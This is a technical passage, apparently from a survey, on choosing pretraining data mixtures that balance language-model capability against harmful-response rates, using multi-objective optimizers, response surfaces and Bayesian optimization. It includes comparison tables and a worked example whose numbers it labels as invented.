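Phan replaced DoReMi's optimizer with methods designed for several objectives. One was MGDA, which *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) brought to deep multi-task networks. At each step it considers all weighted averages of the domain gradients and picks the shortest. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) writes this as

minimize over α: ‖Σᵢ αᵢgᵢ‖²

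with non-negative weights that sum to one. Suppose two domains have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 2). The shortest average is (0.8, 0.4), with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A small step in the opposite direction lowers both losses at the same rate, even though one gradient is twice as long as the other. If the gradients were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the shortest average would be zero and MGDA would stop, because any small step that lowered one loss would raise the other.

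A point where no direction lowers every loss is called Pareto stationary, but it may not be on the frontier. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) explains that a model with non-convex losses can get stuck at such a point while a quite different model dominates it, much as an ordinary optimizer can stop in a local minimum. MGDA also gives developers no way to set their priorities. According to *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020), it finds only one of many possible solutions, and which one depends on where training starts and the path it takes.

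Impartial multi-task learning (IMTL) chooses a direction that has the same projection onto every domain's gradient after each gradient is rescaled to length one. This stops a domain from dominating merely because its gradient is large. Like MGDA, it returns one solution.

EPO, or exact Pareto optimal search, lets the developer state a preference as a ratio between the losses and looks for a frontier point with that ratio. On the ZDT-2 test problem, where the frontier is f₂ = 1 − f₁², a preference for equal values leads to (0.618, 0.618), a point no weighted sum can select. EPO is therefore the most natural of the three for tracing a frontier, with one proxy run for each ratio.

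However, Phan reports EPO results only for ZDT-2. In language models, a ratio between raw losses would mean little because code is far more predictable than books. The developer would have to state the preference relative to a baseline for each domain, as DoReMi does with its reference losses. Retraining on EPO's averaged weights could also fail to reach the chosen point, for the reason Sagawa and colleagues identified.

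### Phan's comparison on the Pile

For the language-model experiments, Phan used 82-million-parameter proxies trained for 10,000 steps. The final models had one billion parameters for the Pile and 210 million for SlimPajama. The hybrid versions in this table sample all domains equally and apply the learned weights to the final model's losses. RegMix and BiMix fit functions to the results of small runs.

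| Method | Pile perplexity | SlimPajama perplexity | Average downstream score, Pile models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default mixture | 12.71 | 13.66 | 47.3 |
| DoReMi | 13.03 | 13.29 | 45.3 |
| DoGE | 15.36 | 17.75 | 44.2 |
| RegMix | 13.00 | 12.94 | 45.4 |
| BiMix | 11.69 | 12.92 | 47.6 |
| MGDA | 11.75 | 12.81 | 48.0 |
| IMTL | 11.66 | 12.81 | 47.7 |
| Hybrid MGDA | 11.42 | 12.75 | 48.3 |
| Hybrid IMTL | 11.32 | 12.74 | 48.3 |
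| Pile-CC only | – | – | 48.6 |

In Phan's run, DoReMi did worse than the default weights on the Pile, with a perplexity of 13.03 against 12.71, which is the opposite of the 2023 result. DoReMi gave Pile-CC 61% of the weight in 2023 but only 5% in Phan's run, where the largest share, 27%, went to the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Phan's proxies were less than a third the size of the 2023 proxies and trained for a twentieth as many steps. Phan also mentions that different tokenizers may lead to different weights.

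The DoGE results differ even more. In the original SlimPajama experiments, DoGE kept the weight on GitHub code low and favoured web text. In Phan's experiments, it gave GitHub about half the weight and the web corpus C4 less than 1%. This suggests that the implementations or settings differed, so Phan's poor scores for DoGE are weak evidence against the original method.

MGDA and IMTL may also have done better simply because the perplexity score averages over the domains equally, which should suit a nearly uniform mixture. IMTL's shares ranged only from 3.7% to 6.2%, and an equal share for each of the Pile's 22 domains would be 4.5%. Phan's comparison doesn't include a uniform mixture, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the optimizer.

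The model trained only on Pile-CC had the best average over the 16 downstream tasks, at 48.6. Its 0.3-point lead over the hybrids is small enough to be noise, but the result shows that a model can do well on such tasks without seeing most of the domains that the perplexity score covers. A frontier of domain losses could therefore leave out a good mixture for a developer who cares about the tasks.

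### Do the learned weights reflect the data?

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *AIOLI*, offered an explanation for the inconsistent results. They showed that DoReMi, DoGE and a related method all behave as if the loss on each domain followed the same linear rule over a short stretch of training:

next Lᵢ = current Lᵢ − b Σⱼ Aᵢⱼpⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of domain j, b is a scaling factor, and Aᵢⱼ measures how much training on domain j lowers the loss on domain i. The rule fits real training runs well, explaining about 95% of the variation in loss. The methods differ in how they set the A values. DoReMi sets every entry to zero except those for a domain's effect on itself, so it ignores the possibility that, for example, web text helps with encyclopedia articles. DoGE estimates all the entries from gradients.

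Chen and colleagues estimated the true values by training on many different mixtures. Methods whose values were closer to these estimates tended to produce better models, although closeness explained only about half the variation in performance. They then built Aioli, which trains in short bursts that each concentrate on one domain, records how all the losses change, and uses those changes to update the mixture. The table shows results for 160-million-parameter models on parts of SlimPajama. The last three columns give the change in average perplexity relative to uniform sampling, so negative numbers are improvements.

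| Domains | Uniform | DoReMi | DoGE | Aioli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, Stack Exchange | 16.53 | −0.31 | +0.42 | −0.21 |
| GitHub, C4 | 35.99 | +5.30 | +0.18 | −0.34 |
| Books, Stack Exchange | 47.19 | −0.22 | −0.68 | −0.44 |
| arXiv, books, Stack Exchange | 35.11 | −0.39 | +1.84 | −0.23 |
| Common Crawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.58 | +6.90 | +0.60 | −0.20 |
| All seven | 26.43 | +0.70 | +0.95 | −0.24 |

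DoReMi beat uniform sampling on three of the six sets and DoGE on one. DoReMi's gains were below half a point, while its worst result was 6.9 points worse than uniform sampling. Average perplexity isn't quite a fair test of a method designed to reduce the worst excess loss, but Xie and colleagues had also presented DoReMi as a way to improve models overall. Aioli improved on uniform sampling on all six sets, though only by about a quarter of a point on average.

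Aioli might also be easier to adapt to safety, because it measures how scores change and doesn't need the gradients of its objectives. A developer could in principle use it to track a toxicity score, but the changes over a short burst of training would probably be small compared with the noise in the score. Chen and colleagues used only losses.

In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) found, as Fan and colleagues had in 2023, that DoReMi's weights swing widely throughout the proxy run. They attribute the swings to noise in the losses, because a language model usually sees each document only once, and argue that DoReMi needs a very long run before its average weights settle. Their alternative, ByDoRe, learns a probability distribution over mixtures. A small network takes the current domain losses as input and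 adjusts the distribution to lower the loss on validation text, while a penalty keeps the distribution from concentrating too quickly on one mixture.

They tested the methods on 17 Pile domains, with one-million-parameter proxies and one-billion-parameter final models trained on 150 billion tokens:

| Mixture | Average downstream score | Search cost (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen | 45.75 | – |
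| Pile-CC only | 47.83 | – |
| DoReMi | 47.94 | 2.10 × 10¹⁸ |
| RegMix | 48.22 | 3.07 × 10¹⁸ |
| ByDoRe | 48.50 | 2.40 × 10¹⁶ |

DoReMi's search used 87 times as much compute as ByDoRe's, and RegMix's used even more. Training one final model takes about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, so DoReMi's search added only roughly 0.2%. The swings in the domain weights are a more serious problem than the compute, because they make the final mixture depend on when the run stops.

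DoReMi beat the human-chosen mixture by 2.2 points here, unlike in Phan's comparison. But it gave 61% of the weight to Pile-CC, and training on Pile-CC alone did almost as well. Much of DoReMi's benefit on the Pile may therefore come from replacing specialized text with general web text, so a developer whose corpus is already mostly web text probably wouldn't gain as much.

A reweighting run takes little enough compute to be worth trying for one or two candidate mixtures. The developer should run it twice, with different seeds and lengths, and distrust the weights if the two mixtures differ by much more than a few percentage points per domain. The developer should then compare the candidates with a uniform mixture and the current one in ordinary proxy runs, measuring harmful responses and over-refusal directly.

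## Predicting the frontier from a few small runs

A reweighting run yields one mixture. The main alternative is to train many small models, each on a different fixed mixture, and fit a function, called a response surface, that predicts the results of training on untested mixtures. By fitting one surface per objective, a developer can estimate the whole frontier from the same runs.

### The procedure

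1. Choose a set of mixtures that covers the part of the simplex worth considering.
2. Train a proxy model on each mixture and measure every objective separately.
3. For each objective, fit a response surface that takes the mixture weights and returns a predicted score.
4. Predict the scores of a large number of untried mixtures.
5. Discard every mixture whose predicted result is dominated by another's. The rest form the predicted frontier, and each point on it comes with the mixture that should produce it.

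*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar procedure for coding models. The team trained about 60 proxies of half a billion parameters each on mixtures of more than 50 groups of data. They then fitted a surface to predict each of five kinds of capability and chose the mixture with the best weighted sum of predictions. In a test with a three-billion-parameter model, this mixture improved the score on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, by 43% relative to a hand-designed mixture, but lowered the score on ARC Challenge by 6.8%. The team needed only one mixture, but could have used the same surfaces to map the trade-off between programming and commonsense reasoning without training another proxy.

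The main reason to fit the objectives separately is that a developer can then use the predicted capability error and harmful-response rate of each mixture to compute any weighted sum or Chebyshev score, or to apply any limit. A surface fitted to the average of the two doesn't allow this, because it would give the same prediction for a mixture with scores of 0.30 and 0.50 as for one with scores of 0.50 and 0.30, and changing the weights later could not separate them. A developer who kept the individual scores can easily correct the mistake, because refitting takes seconds.

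*Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists this reuse of proxies as an advantage over methods such as DoReMi and DoGE, which need a new proxy run for each new target. *MergeMix* (2026) also fits one surface per capability and lets the user choose how to combine them afterwards. To save compute, it imitates each mixture by merging the parameters of existing models instead of training a new model.

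Separate surfaces can also be more accurate. In the Olmix study, Chen and colleagues scored models on 52 tasks by the number of bits needed to encode each byte of the correct answer, where lower is better. They fitted the results at three levels of detail and compared the predictions with real scores on mixtures left out of the fit. They then trained one-billion-parameter models on the mixtures that each approach recommended:

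| Surfaces fitted | Correlation with real scores | Bits per byte of final model |
|---|---|---|
| One per task | 0.983 | 0.765 |
| One each for mathematics, code and question answering | 0.958 | 0.777 |
| One for the overall average | 0.866 | 0.774 |

Fitting each task separately gave the best final model, but only by about 0.01 bits per byte. Grouping the tasks into three families improved the predictions but not the final model. Chen and colleagues attribute this mismatch to noise in going from small models to large ones.

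### Three kinds of response surface

The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several kinds of function that researchers have fitted to proxy runs, including decision trees, exponentials and quadratics. These functions differ in how many runs they need and what shapes they can represent.

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used decision trees. They trained 512 language models of one million parameters each on random mixtures of 17 domains from the Pile, with a billion tokens per model. They drew the mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate shares that sum to one. They based the distribution on how much text each domain had, and varied its settings so that some mixtures were spread over many domains and others were concentrated in a few. They chose the loss on Pile-CC, the general web text, as the objective because it tracked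 performance on downstream tasks better than the loss on any other domain.

They fitted a linear function and LightGBM, a program that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Predicting the loss for a million new mixtures took less than ten seconds of processor time. They averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss to get the final mixture. To test the predictions, they trained 64 one-billion-parameter models on other mixtures. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with LightGBM and 0.88 with the linear function. The recommended mixture averaged 47.3 on 14 downstream tasks, compared with 45.1 for the human-chosen mixture and 46.8 for both DoReMi's published weights and Pile-CC alone.

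RegMix needs two changes before it can trace a frontier. It optimizes a single loss, so each additional objective needs its own surface. It also averages the best 100 mixtures, which makes sense only when they all serve the same goal. The average of a very safe mixture and a very capable one could be worse than either for every developer, particularly if the frontier curves inward between them.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, looked for an explicit formula. They began with mixtures of just two domains, GitHub code and web text. After they subtracted a constant from each domain's loss, the logarithm of what remained fell in a straight line as that domain's share rose. For more domains they proposed

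Lᵢ(w) = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼwⱼ)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on validation domain i and wⱼ is the share of training domain j. The constant cᵢ is the part of the loss that changing the mixture can't remove. A negative tᵢⱼ means text from domain j lowers the loss on domain i. People often call this the log-linear form.

With M training domains, the formula has M + 2 coefficients for each loss it predicts, or 19 for the 17 Pile domains. Only M + 1 of these are free. Because the shares sum to one, adding the same number to every tᵢⱼ has the same effect as multiplying kᵢ by a constant.

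Ye and colleagues fitted this formula to 24 mixtures of code, books and web text and tested it on eight more. Its average error for the loss on code was 0.037, while always guessing the midpoint of the observed range gave an error of 0.876. A formula with a separate exponential for each domain had a slightly lower error on code, 0.031, but needed more coefficients. Ye and colleagues ruled out power laws because the predicted loss goes to infinity as a domain's share approaches zero. That would be a serious flaw for safety text, since the natural baseline is a mixture with none of it.

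Mao and Du used Scheffé polynomials, which statisticians developed for recipes and other mixtures. The second-order version is

predicted score = Σᵢ βᵢwᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ βᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ

The first sum alone is the first-order version, where βᵢ is the predicted score for a corpus made entirely of domain i. The model has no separate constant because the shares sum to one. Each βᵢⱼ describes how far the combination of domains i and j departs from the average of their separate effects. For 17 domains, the model has 17 first-order terms and 136 pairwise terms, 153 in all.

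Mao and Du fitted this model to the RegMix data, using a penalty that set weak coefficients to zero and left 80 terms. The four largest interactions all paired Pile-CC with a more specialized domain. The coefficient for Pile-CC and arXiv papers was −2.62. In a half-and-half mixture, this lowers the predicted loss by 2.62 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.66, relative to the average of the predictions for the two corpora alone. ArXiv text was useful in combination with web text, even though its first-order coefficient made it look like a poor choice.

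The table shows how well each surface ranked mixtures that were left out of the fit, at three sizes of model:

| Surface | 1 million parameters | 60 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Scheffé, 17 terms | 0.902 | 0.892 | 0.879 |
| Second-order Scheffé, 80 terms | 0.937 | 0.939 | 0.975 |
| LightGBM | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.962 |

LightGBM was better than the second-order polynomial at the two smaller model sizes. At one billion parameters, the difference between them is well within the uncertainty because there were only 64 mixtures.

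Correlations this high don't guarantee an accurate frontier. The test mixtures varied widely, so many pairs would have been easier to rank than neighbours on a frontier. Also, these surfaces predicted losses, which vary less from run to run than a harmful-response rate based on a few hundred prompts. A one-million-parameter model can't write replies worth judging, so a developer would again need a substitute, such as the loss on well-written safe replies.

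### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A developer varies the share of safety text, w, and divides the rest between web text and mathematics in a fixed ratio, so w determines the whole mixture. Three proxy runs give these results:

| Safety share | Capability error | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

When only one share, w, varies, the log-linear formula becomes c + k exp(tw). If the values of w are evenly spaced, each change in the score is a fixed multiple of the one before. The harmful-response rate falls by 0.20 and then by 0.08, so the multiple is 0.4. Setting exp(0.1t) = 0.4 gives t = −9.16. The first fall equals k(1 − 0.4), so k = 0.333 and c = 0.50 − 0.333 = 0.167. The formula therefore predicts that the harmful-response rate will stay above 16.7% however much safety text the developer adds.

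If the middle run had scored 0.32, the falls would be 0.18 and 0.10, the multiple 0.556, and the floor 0.095. A change of two percentage points in one score therefore moves the predicted floor by seven. A change that small would not be unusual, since the standard error of this score is about 0.02 with 500 test prompts. Neither fit shows this sensitivity, because three coefficients can match three results exactly and leave no errors to inspect.

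Capability error rises by 0.01 and then by 0.02, so the multiple is 2. This gives k = 0.01, t = 6.93 and c = 0.39. The two surfaces together trace the frontier:

| Safety share | Capability error | Harm, middle run at 0.30 | Harm, middle run at 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.05 | 0.404 | 0.377 | 0.397 |
| 0.10 | 0.410 | 0.300 | 0.320 |
| 0.15 | 0.418 | 0.251 | 0.263 |
| 0.20 | 0.430 | 0.220 | 0.220 |
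| 0.30 | 0.470 | 0.188 | 0.164 |
| 0.40 | 0.550 | 0.175 | 0.134 |

Capability error always rises with w and harm always falls, so no mixture in this family dominates another. The two versions of the harm surface differ by little more than the 0.02 change that separates them up to a share of 0.20, but they diverge beyond the last run. If the developer required a harmful-response rate of at most 15%, no mixture would meet that limit under the first version, while under the second, a mixture with 34% safety text would meet it with a capability error of about 0.50. It would be sensible to train another proxy at a share of 0.3 or 0.4 before relying on either version.

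A developer whose priorities change can recalculate the best share without new runs. With a weight of 0.8 on capability error and 0.2 on harm, the first version of the surfaces gives a best share of about 15%. Raising the weight on capability error to 0.9 lowers it to about 10%.

If the developer had fitted only the average of the two objectives, they would have wrongly concluded that a corpus of nothing but safety text was best. The averages are 0.45, 0.355 and 0.325, and the same formula fitted to them keeps falling towards 0.311 as the share of safety text grows. Fitting the objectives separately gives an average that reaches its minimum of 0.323 at a share of about 24% and rises to 0.363 at 40%. The single fit misses this minimum because a log-linear function can only rise or only fall along any straight line through the simplex, so its best mixture is always at a corner unless something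 else restricts the choice. A sum of several such functions can have its minimum between the corners.

The capability surface is invalid above a safety share of about 59%, where it predicts an error rate of more than 100%.

### How many runs, and on which mixtures

Chen and colleagues tested how small a proxy can be by training proxies and one-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and comparing the rankings. The correlation was 0.73 for one-million-parameter proxies and about 0.89 for those with 15 million or more. They also found in RegMix's public code that its "1M" model was actually closer to 15 million parameters, which would explain why RegMix succeeded with such small models despite the lower correlation at one million. Chen and colleagues used 30-million-parameter proxies trained on 3 billion tokens each.

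Olmix also varied the number of runs for sets of 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. The log-linear formula has one more free coefficient than there are domains, so m domains need at least m + 1 runs. With three times that many, 3(m + 1), the recommended mixtures were about as good as the best found with any number of runs tested. That is 12 runs for three domains, 54 for 17 and 75 for 24. The worked example has two domains, safety text and a fixed blend of everything else, so by this rule it should have had nine runs instead of three. Adding objectives doesn't itself require more runs, because each run can be scored on all of them, but a noisy safety score may need more runs than the smooth measures used in Olmix.

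The best kind of surface depends on the number of runs. With 24 domains and 25 runs, the most accurate was a sum of power laws from an earlier method, BiMix. The log-linear formula was the most accurate from 75 runs upwards, and LightGBM, which uses decision trees, needed more than 118 to fit well. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why papers disagree about which function works best. RegMix had 512 runs, enough to use decision trees.

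The choice of mixtures also matters. When the domains were topics within one web corpus, leaving some topics out of each run worked better, probably because a few topics were of little use. Including every domain in every run worked better when the domains were sources that people had already selected for quality. Random mixtures centred on the corpus's natural proportions worked about as well as those centred on a mixture known to be good, but centring them on a poor mixture clearly hurt the final model.

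Mao and Du asked whether deliberately chosen mixtures could replace random ones. They used I-optimality, which picks the set of runs that minimizes the average variance of the predictions across the simplex. Because they didn't want to assume that interactions mattered, they weighted the first-order and second-order Scheffé models equally. The resulting designs mostly used shares of 0, 0.5 and 1. These shares are efficient for fitting a polynomial, since a pure corpus gives a first-order coefficient and an even mixture of two domains gives their interaction.

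For the same number of runs, random designs had more than ten times the average prediction variance of chosen designs. The number of runs needed fell by much less, because the random design already ranked mixtures well. In simulations, roughly 350 chosen runs ranked the mixtures as accurately as RegMix's 512 random ones. Mao and Du describe this as a reduction of about 25%, though 350 runs would be closer to a third fewer.

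These simulations favour the chosen designs because Mao and Du generated the results from their own fitted polynomial, which made the formula correct by construction. They acknowledge that thresholds or strong local irregularities could make the polynomial too restrictive. A developer who expects to use between 0% and 20% safety text would also learn little about that range from runs at 50% and 100%. It is probably better to set an upper limit on the safety share first and then choose an efficient design within it. The developer can also choose runs one at a time in light of earlier results, as the next section describes.

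Another way to save runs is to give the surface more information about each mixture. Belenki and colleagues trained one model on each domain alone. For any mixture, they averaged these models' next-token probabilities, using the mixture weights, and calculated the loss of the combined prediction on each validation set. This roughly estimates the loss of a model trained on the mixture and takes almost no compute once the probabilities are stored. Adding these estimates as inputs raised the rank correlation to 0.95, from 0.65 for a linear surface and 0.81 for a tree-based one. The method gave useful surfaces with 25 proxy runs on the seven domains of SlimPajama. It works for losses, including the loss on safe replies, but not directly for a harmful-response rate.

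*RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao et al., 2026) uses the losses recorded partway through each proxy run as well as the final loss, and changes the mixture during training. With 128 proxy runs, it produced models that did slightly better on downstream tasks than those trained on the RegMix mixture from 512 proxy runs. It still predicts only one loss and leaves multiple objectives to future work.

Searching even a good surface for the best mixture tends to select mixtures whose performance it overestimates. Chen and colleagues saw this when they solved for the exact minimum of their predicted score. Adding a penalty for moving away from the corpus's natural proportions gave a mixture with a worse predicted score, but it produced a better one-billion-parameter model. The same problem affects every part of a predicted frontier, so the frontier is likely to look better than the real one. Keeping candidates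 close to mixtures that have been trained reduces this risk.

### Responses that simple formulas miss

A surface can fit every run and still have the wrong shape. In the worked example, a second-order Scheffé polynomial would also have matched all three harmful-response rates exactly. But it would predict that the rate falls to a minimum of 0.218 at a safety share of about 22%, then rises to 0.42 at a share of 40%. The exponential predicts 0.175 at that share. Under the polynomial, every mixture with more than about 22% safety text is dominated, because both capability and safety get worse.

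This kind of reversal does happen. *On the Pareto Front of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 200 translation models trained with different sampling ratios. When two languages each had 10 million training examples, giving one a larger share improved it at the expense of the other, so the models traced an ordinary frontier. When one language, Chinese, had only 260,000 examples, raising its share from 10% improved translation into Chinese at first and then made it worse, while the other language got worse throughout. Mixtures with roughly 40% to 90% Chinese were therefore dominated by mixtures with less Chinese.

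The cause was overfitting, because a large share of a small dataset means repeating the same examples many times. The study modelled the loss on each language as the sum of a term that falls with its share, p, and one that rises with it:

loss = (0.07p)^(−0.20) + (D^(−0.33) − 0.50)(1.18p)^(1.21) + constant

D is the number of training examples in millions. For a language with 260,000 examples, the formula puts the minimum loss at a share of about 34%. For one with 10 million, the factor containing D is slightly negative, so the loss keeps falling as the share increases. This "double power law" also described languages that weren't used to fit it, once its constant was adjusted. However, the exponents changed with model size. The second exponent rose from 1.21 at 64 million parameters to 3.43 at 317 million, so the minimum found with a small proxy may not be right for a larger model.

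Safety text is often scarce, so it could behave like the smaller translation dataset if a developer repeats it enough. A later section covers limits on repetition, which rule out some of these mixtures.

Prediction is also difficult when accuracy changes sharply at a threshold in the mixture. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and tested how many facts the models remembered. Models with 70 million parameters remembered almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. With a larger set of biographies, models with 410 million parameters stayed near zero up to a 30% share and reached 80% accuracy at a 40% share. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a 20% share, the smaller model still remembered almost nothing after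 seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model lowers its total loss most by learning whatever reduces loss most per unit of capacity, so it learns biographies only when they are common enough. Larger models have more capacity, so their threshold is lower. The same sharp change appeared in validation loss and in a simple mathematical task, so it wasn't an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong.

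A surface fitted only to runs below the threshold would be flat, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the domain had no effect. This is a particular worry when one objective is to limit hazardous knowledge, because small proxies might learn nothing from a small share of hazardous text that a large model would retain well. The experiments concerned facts, so it isn't clear whether refusals or general attitudes have similar thresholds.

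More recent work found turning points in larger models trained on less scarce data. Xu and Zheng (2026), in *Everything in Moderation*, continued training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30 mixtures of five kinds of logic problem, with five seeds for each mixture. Accuracy on each kind of problem was highest when that kind made up a moderate share of the training data, and the fitted peaks ranged from 9.9% for ciphers to 35.1% for puzzles. Curves fitted to 24 of the mixtures predicted accuracy on the other six to within about one to three percentage points.

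The peaks are less certain than the general shape. With a four-billion-parameter model, their shifts ranged from 17.5 points down to 3.8 points up. The five peaks also add up to slightly more than 100%, so no mixture could reach them all. They describe what happened on average as one share changed and the others changed with it. Xu and Zheng therefore advise against treating them as the coordinates of a single best mixture.

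For safety text, the closest evidence comes from fine-tuning. In *GR-SAP* (2026), mixing safety data into fine-tuning at a ratio of 0.1 reduced harmful responses, but raising the ratio towards 0.3 often increased them again. For a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on school mathematics, the harm score rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. *DataRx* (2026) reports that the result depends on the safety dataset. A small amount of one dataset sharply reduced the success rate of attacks, though adding more sometimes raised it. Adding more of another dataset made the model less safe. More safety text in pretraining may not have the same effect, because fine-tuning starts from a model that already refuses harmful requests. Still, these results make it risky to assume that harm always falls and levels off at a minimum as safety text increases.

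The developer can plot each objective against each share before choosing a formula, and keep some runs out of the fit to test it. If the errors on those runs are clearly larger than the variation between seeds, the fitted surface probably has the wrong shape. The log-linear formula can't represent a turning point in a single objective, though a quadratic can. Neither can reproduce a sharp threshold, so if the developer suspects one, more runs on either side of it will help more than a more complex formula.

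### Fitting the frontier itself

One can also fit a curve directly to results on the frontier, without predicting the outcome of every mixture. *Bézier Simplex Fitting* (Kobayashi, Hamada and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that many problems have frontiers with a simple structure. With two objectives, such a frontier is a curve from the best result on one objective to the best result on the other. With three, it is a curved triangle whose edges are the frontiers for each pair of objectives.

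For two objectives, they use a Bézier curve, which is common in computer graphics:

b(t) = Σ_d C(D, d) t^d (1 − t)^(D−d) p_d

Here d runs from 0 to D, the degree of the curve, and C(D, d) is the number of ways to choose d things from D. As t goes from 0 to 1, the curve moves from the first control point, p₀, to the last, p_D, bending towards the control points in between. In the worked example, the degree-two curve that passes through the three runs, with the middle run at t = 0.5, has its middle control point at (0.405, 0.24). At t = 0.25, this curve gives a capability error of 0.404 and a harmful-response rate of 0.385. The two response surfaces give almost the same rate at that capability error.

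In general, the value of t for each result is unknown, so the fitting procedure alternates between finding the point on the curve nearest each result and adjusting the control points to reduce the remaining distances.

A surface of degree D for M objectives has C(D + M − 1, D) control points, so a cubic surface has 10 for three objectives and 35 for five. To avoid estimating all of these at once, Kobayashi and colleagues first fit the best result for each single objective, then the frontier for each pair, and then the rest. For a cubic surface with three objectives, only one control point is left after the pairs. They described a five-objective frontier with only tens of results. The degree still has to be high enough to fit the frontier, and *Asymptotic Risk of Bezier Simplex Fitting* (2019) gives examples of frontiers that need degree two and others that need degree three.

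A developer can't tell which mixture to train from a curve through the outcomes alone. The same method can also fit the mixtures, since *A Two-phase Framework with a Bézier Simplex-based Interpolation Method* (2022) applies it to the solutions that produce a frontier. Intermediate values of t would then give new mixtures to try.

The method depends on its assumption about the frontier's structure. For Xin and colleagues' French and Romanian models, one mixture gave the best test loss in both languages, so there was no curve to fit. If a frontier had a gap, the Bézier curve would run straight across it. The method also needs results that are already close to the frontier and does not use dominated runs, whereas a response surface uses every run. With only a few dozen proxies, most of which may be dominated, response surfaces are the better starting point. A Bézier curve is more useful later,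 for interpolating between mixtures that further runs have shown to be good.

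## Searching for several frontier points at once

The response surfaces in the previous section are mostly fitted to runs that the developer chose before seeing any results, so many of those runs may lie far from the frontier. The developer can instead train models on a few mixtures and use their scores to choose the next mixtures. Multi-objective Bayesian optimization does this while keeping the objectives separate, so a single search produces a set of undominated results.

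### How the search chooses a mixture

1. Train proxies on a small initial set of mixtures and measure every objective.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to each objective.
3. For each untried mixture, calculate how much hypervolume its result would add, on average, to the results so far.
4. Train a proxy on the mixture with the highest expected gain and record its scores.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then keep the undominated results.

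A Gaussian process is a response surface that gives an uncertainty along with each prediction. It doesn't rely on a fixed formula such as an exponential or a polynomial. It assumes only that similar mixtures have similar scores, and it needs a rule for how quickly the similarity fades. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, use a common rule, in which the scores of mixtures w and w′ have the correlation

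exp(−‖w − w′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here ‖w − w′‖ is the distance between the mixtures in the simplex, and ℓ is a length scale estimated from the runs. If ℓ is 0.1, an 80/15/5 split of web text, mathematics and safety text has a correlation of 0.78 with a 75/15/10 split and almost none with a 50/20/30 split.

Suppose the developer initially expects a harmful-response rate of 0.40 for every mixture, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the measurement error is 0.02. One run on the 80/15/5 mixture then gives a rate of 0.50. The Gaussian process now predicts 0.475 for 75/15/10, with a standard deviation of 0.065. For 50/20/30, the prediction stays at 0.40 and the standard deviation at 0.10, because that mixture is too far from 80/15/5 for the run to be informative.

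### A choice between two candidates

In the invented example, runs A, B, C and E are undominated and the reference point is (0.70, 0.70). Suppose the Gaussian processes predict a capability error of 0.44 and a harmful-response rate of 0.36 for an untried mixture, F, and values of 0.66 and 0.10 for another, G.

F would fill part of the gap between B and C. From 0.44 to 0.50 on the capability axis, it would lower the best harmful-response rate from B's 0.40 to 0.36, which adds 0.06 × 0.04 = 0.0024. It adds nothing beyond 0.50, where C's rate is already lower. G would extend the frontier past E. From 0.66 to 0.70, it would lower the best rate from 0.20 to 0.10, which adds 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.0040. Because G adds more, the search would train it, even though it would get two-thirds of the benchmark questions wrong.

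If the developer had set the worst acceptable capability error at 0.68, G would add only 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0020 and the search would train F. A difference of two percentage points in the reference point, which few developers could justify either way, therefore decides which mixture is trained next. It makes sense to fix the reference point before the search, based on the worst model the developer would release. Taking it from the worst result so far is risky, because one terrible run would move it outwards and shift later runs to the ends of the frontier. Changing it after the search also makes it too easy to choose a value that makes a favourite method look better.

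The reference point can also set a firm requirement. With a limit of 0.25 on harmful responses, F adds nothing, while G still adds 0.0040.

These figures are correct only if the predictions are exact. To account for uncertainty, the search uses expected hypervolume improvement, which averages the gain over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability under the Gaussian processes. Suppose F's harmful-response rate is equally likely to be 0.28 or 0.44. At 0.44, B dominates F and the gain is zero. At 0.28, F adds 0.0072 between B and C and 0.0060 below C, or 0.0132 in total. The average is 0.0066, almost three times the gain at the predicted rate of 0.36, because a good result can add a lot of hypervolume and a bad one removes none. With the same uncertainty, G's average gain is still 0.0040, so the search would now choose F. Averaging in this way leads the search to explore mixtures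 whose results are uncertain.

### Noise and batches

The simplest version of the criterion takes the measured scores of earlier runs at face value. If B's 0.40 was partly luck, the search will overlook mixtures that are better than B really is. The noisy version, which Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy published in 2021, averages over the true scores of the earlier runs as well:

expected gain(w) = E[HV(f(W) ∪ {f(w)}) − HV(f(W))]

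HV is the hypervolume, W is the set of mixtures already trained, and f gives the true scores, which the Gaussian processes only estimate. Repeating an earlier mixture has an expected gain of zero because its true scores are already counted. The search therefore won't schedule repeat seeds by itself, and the developer has to budget for them separately.

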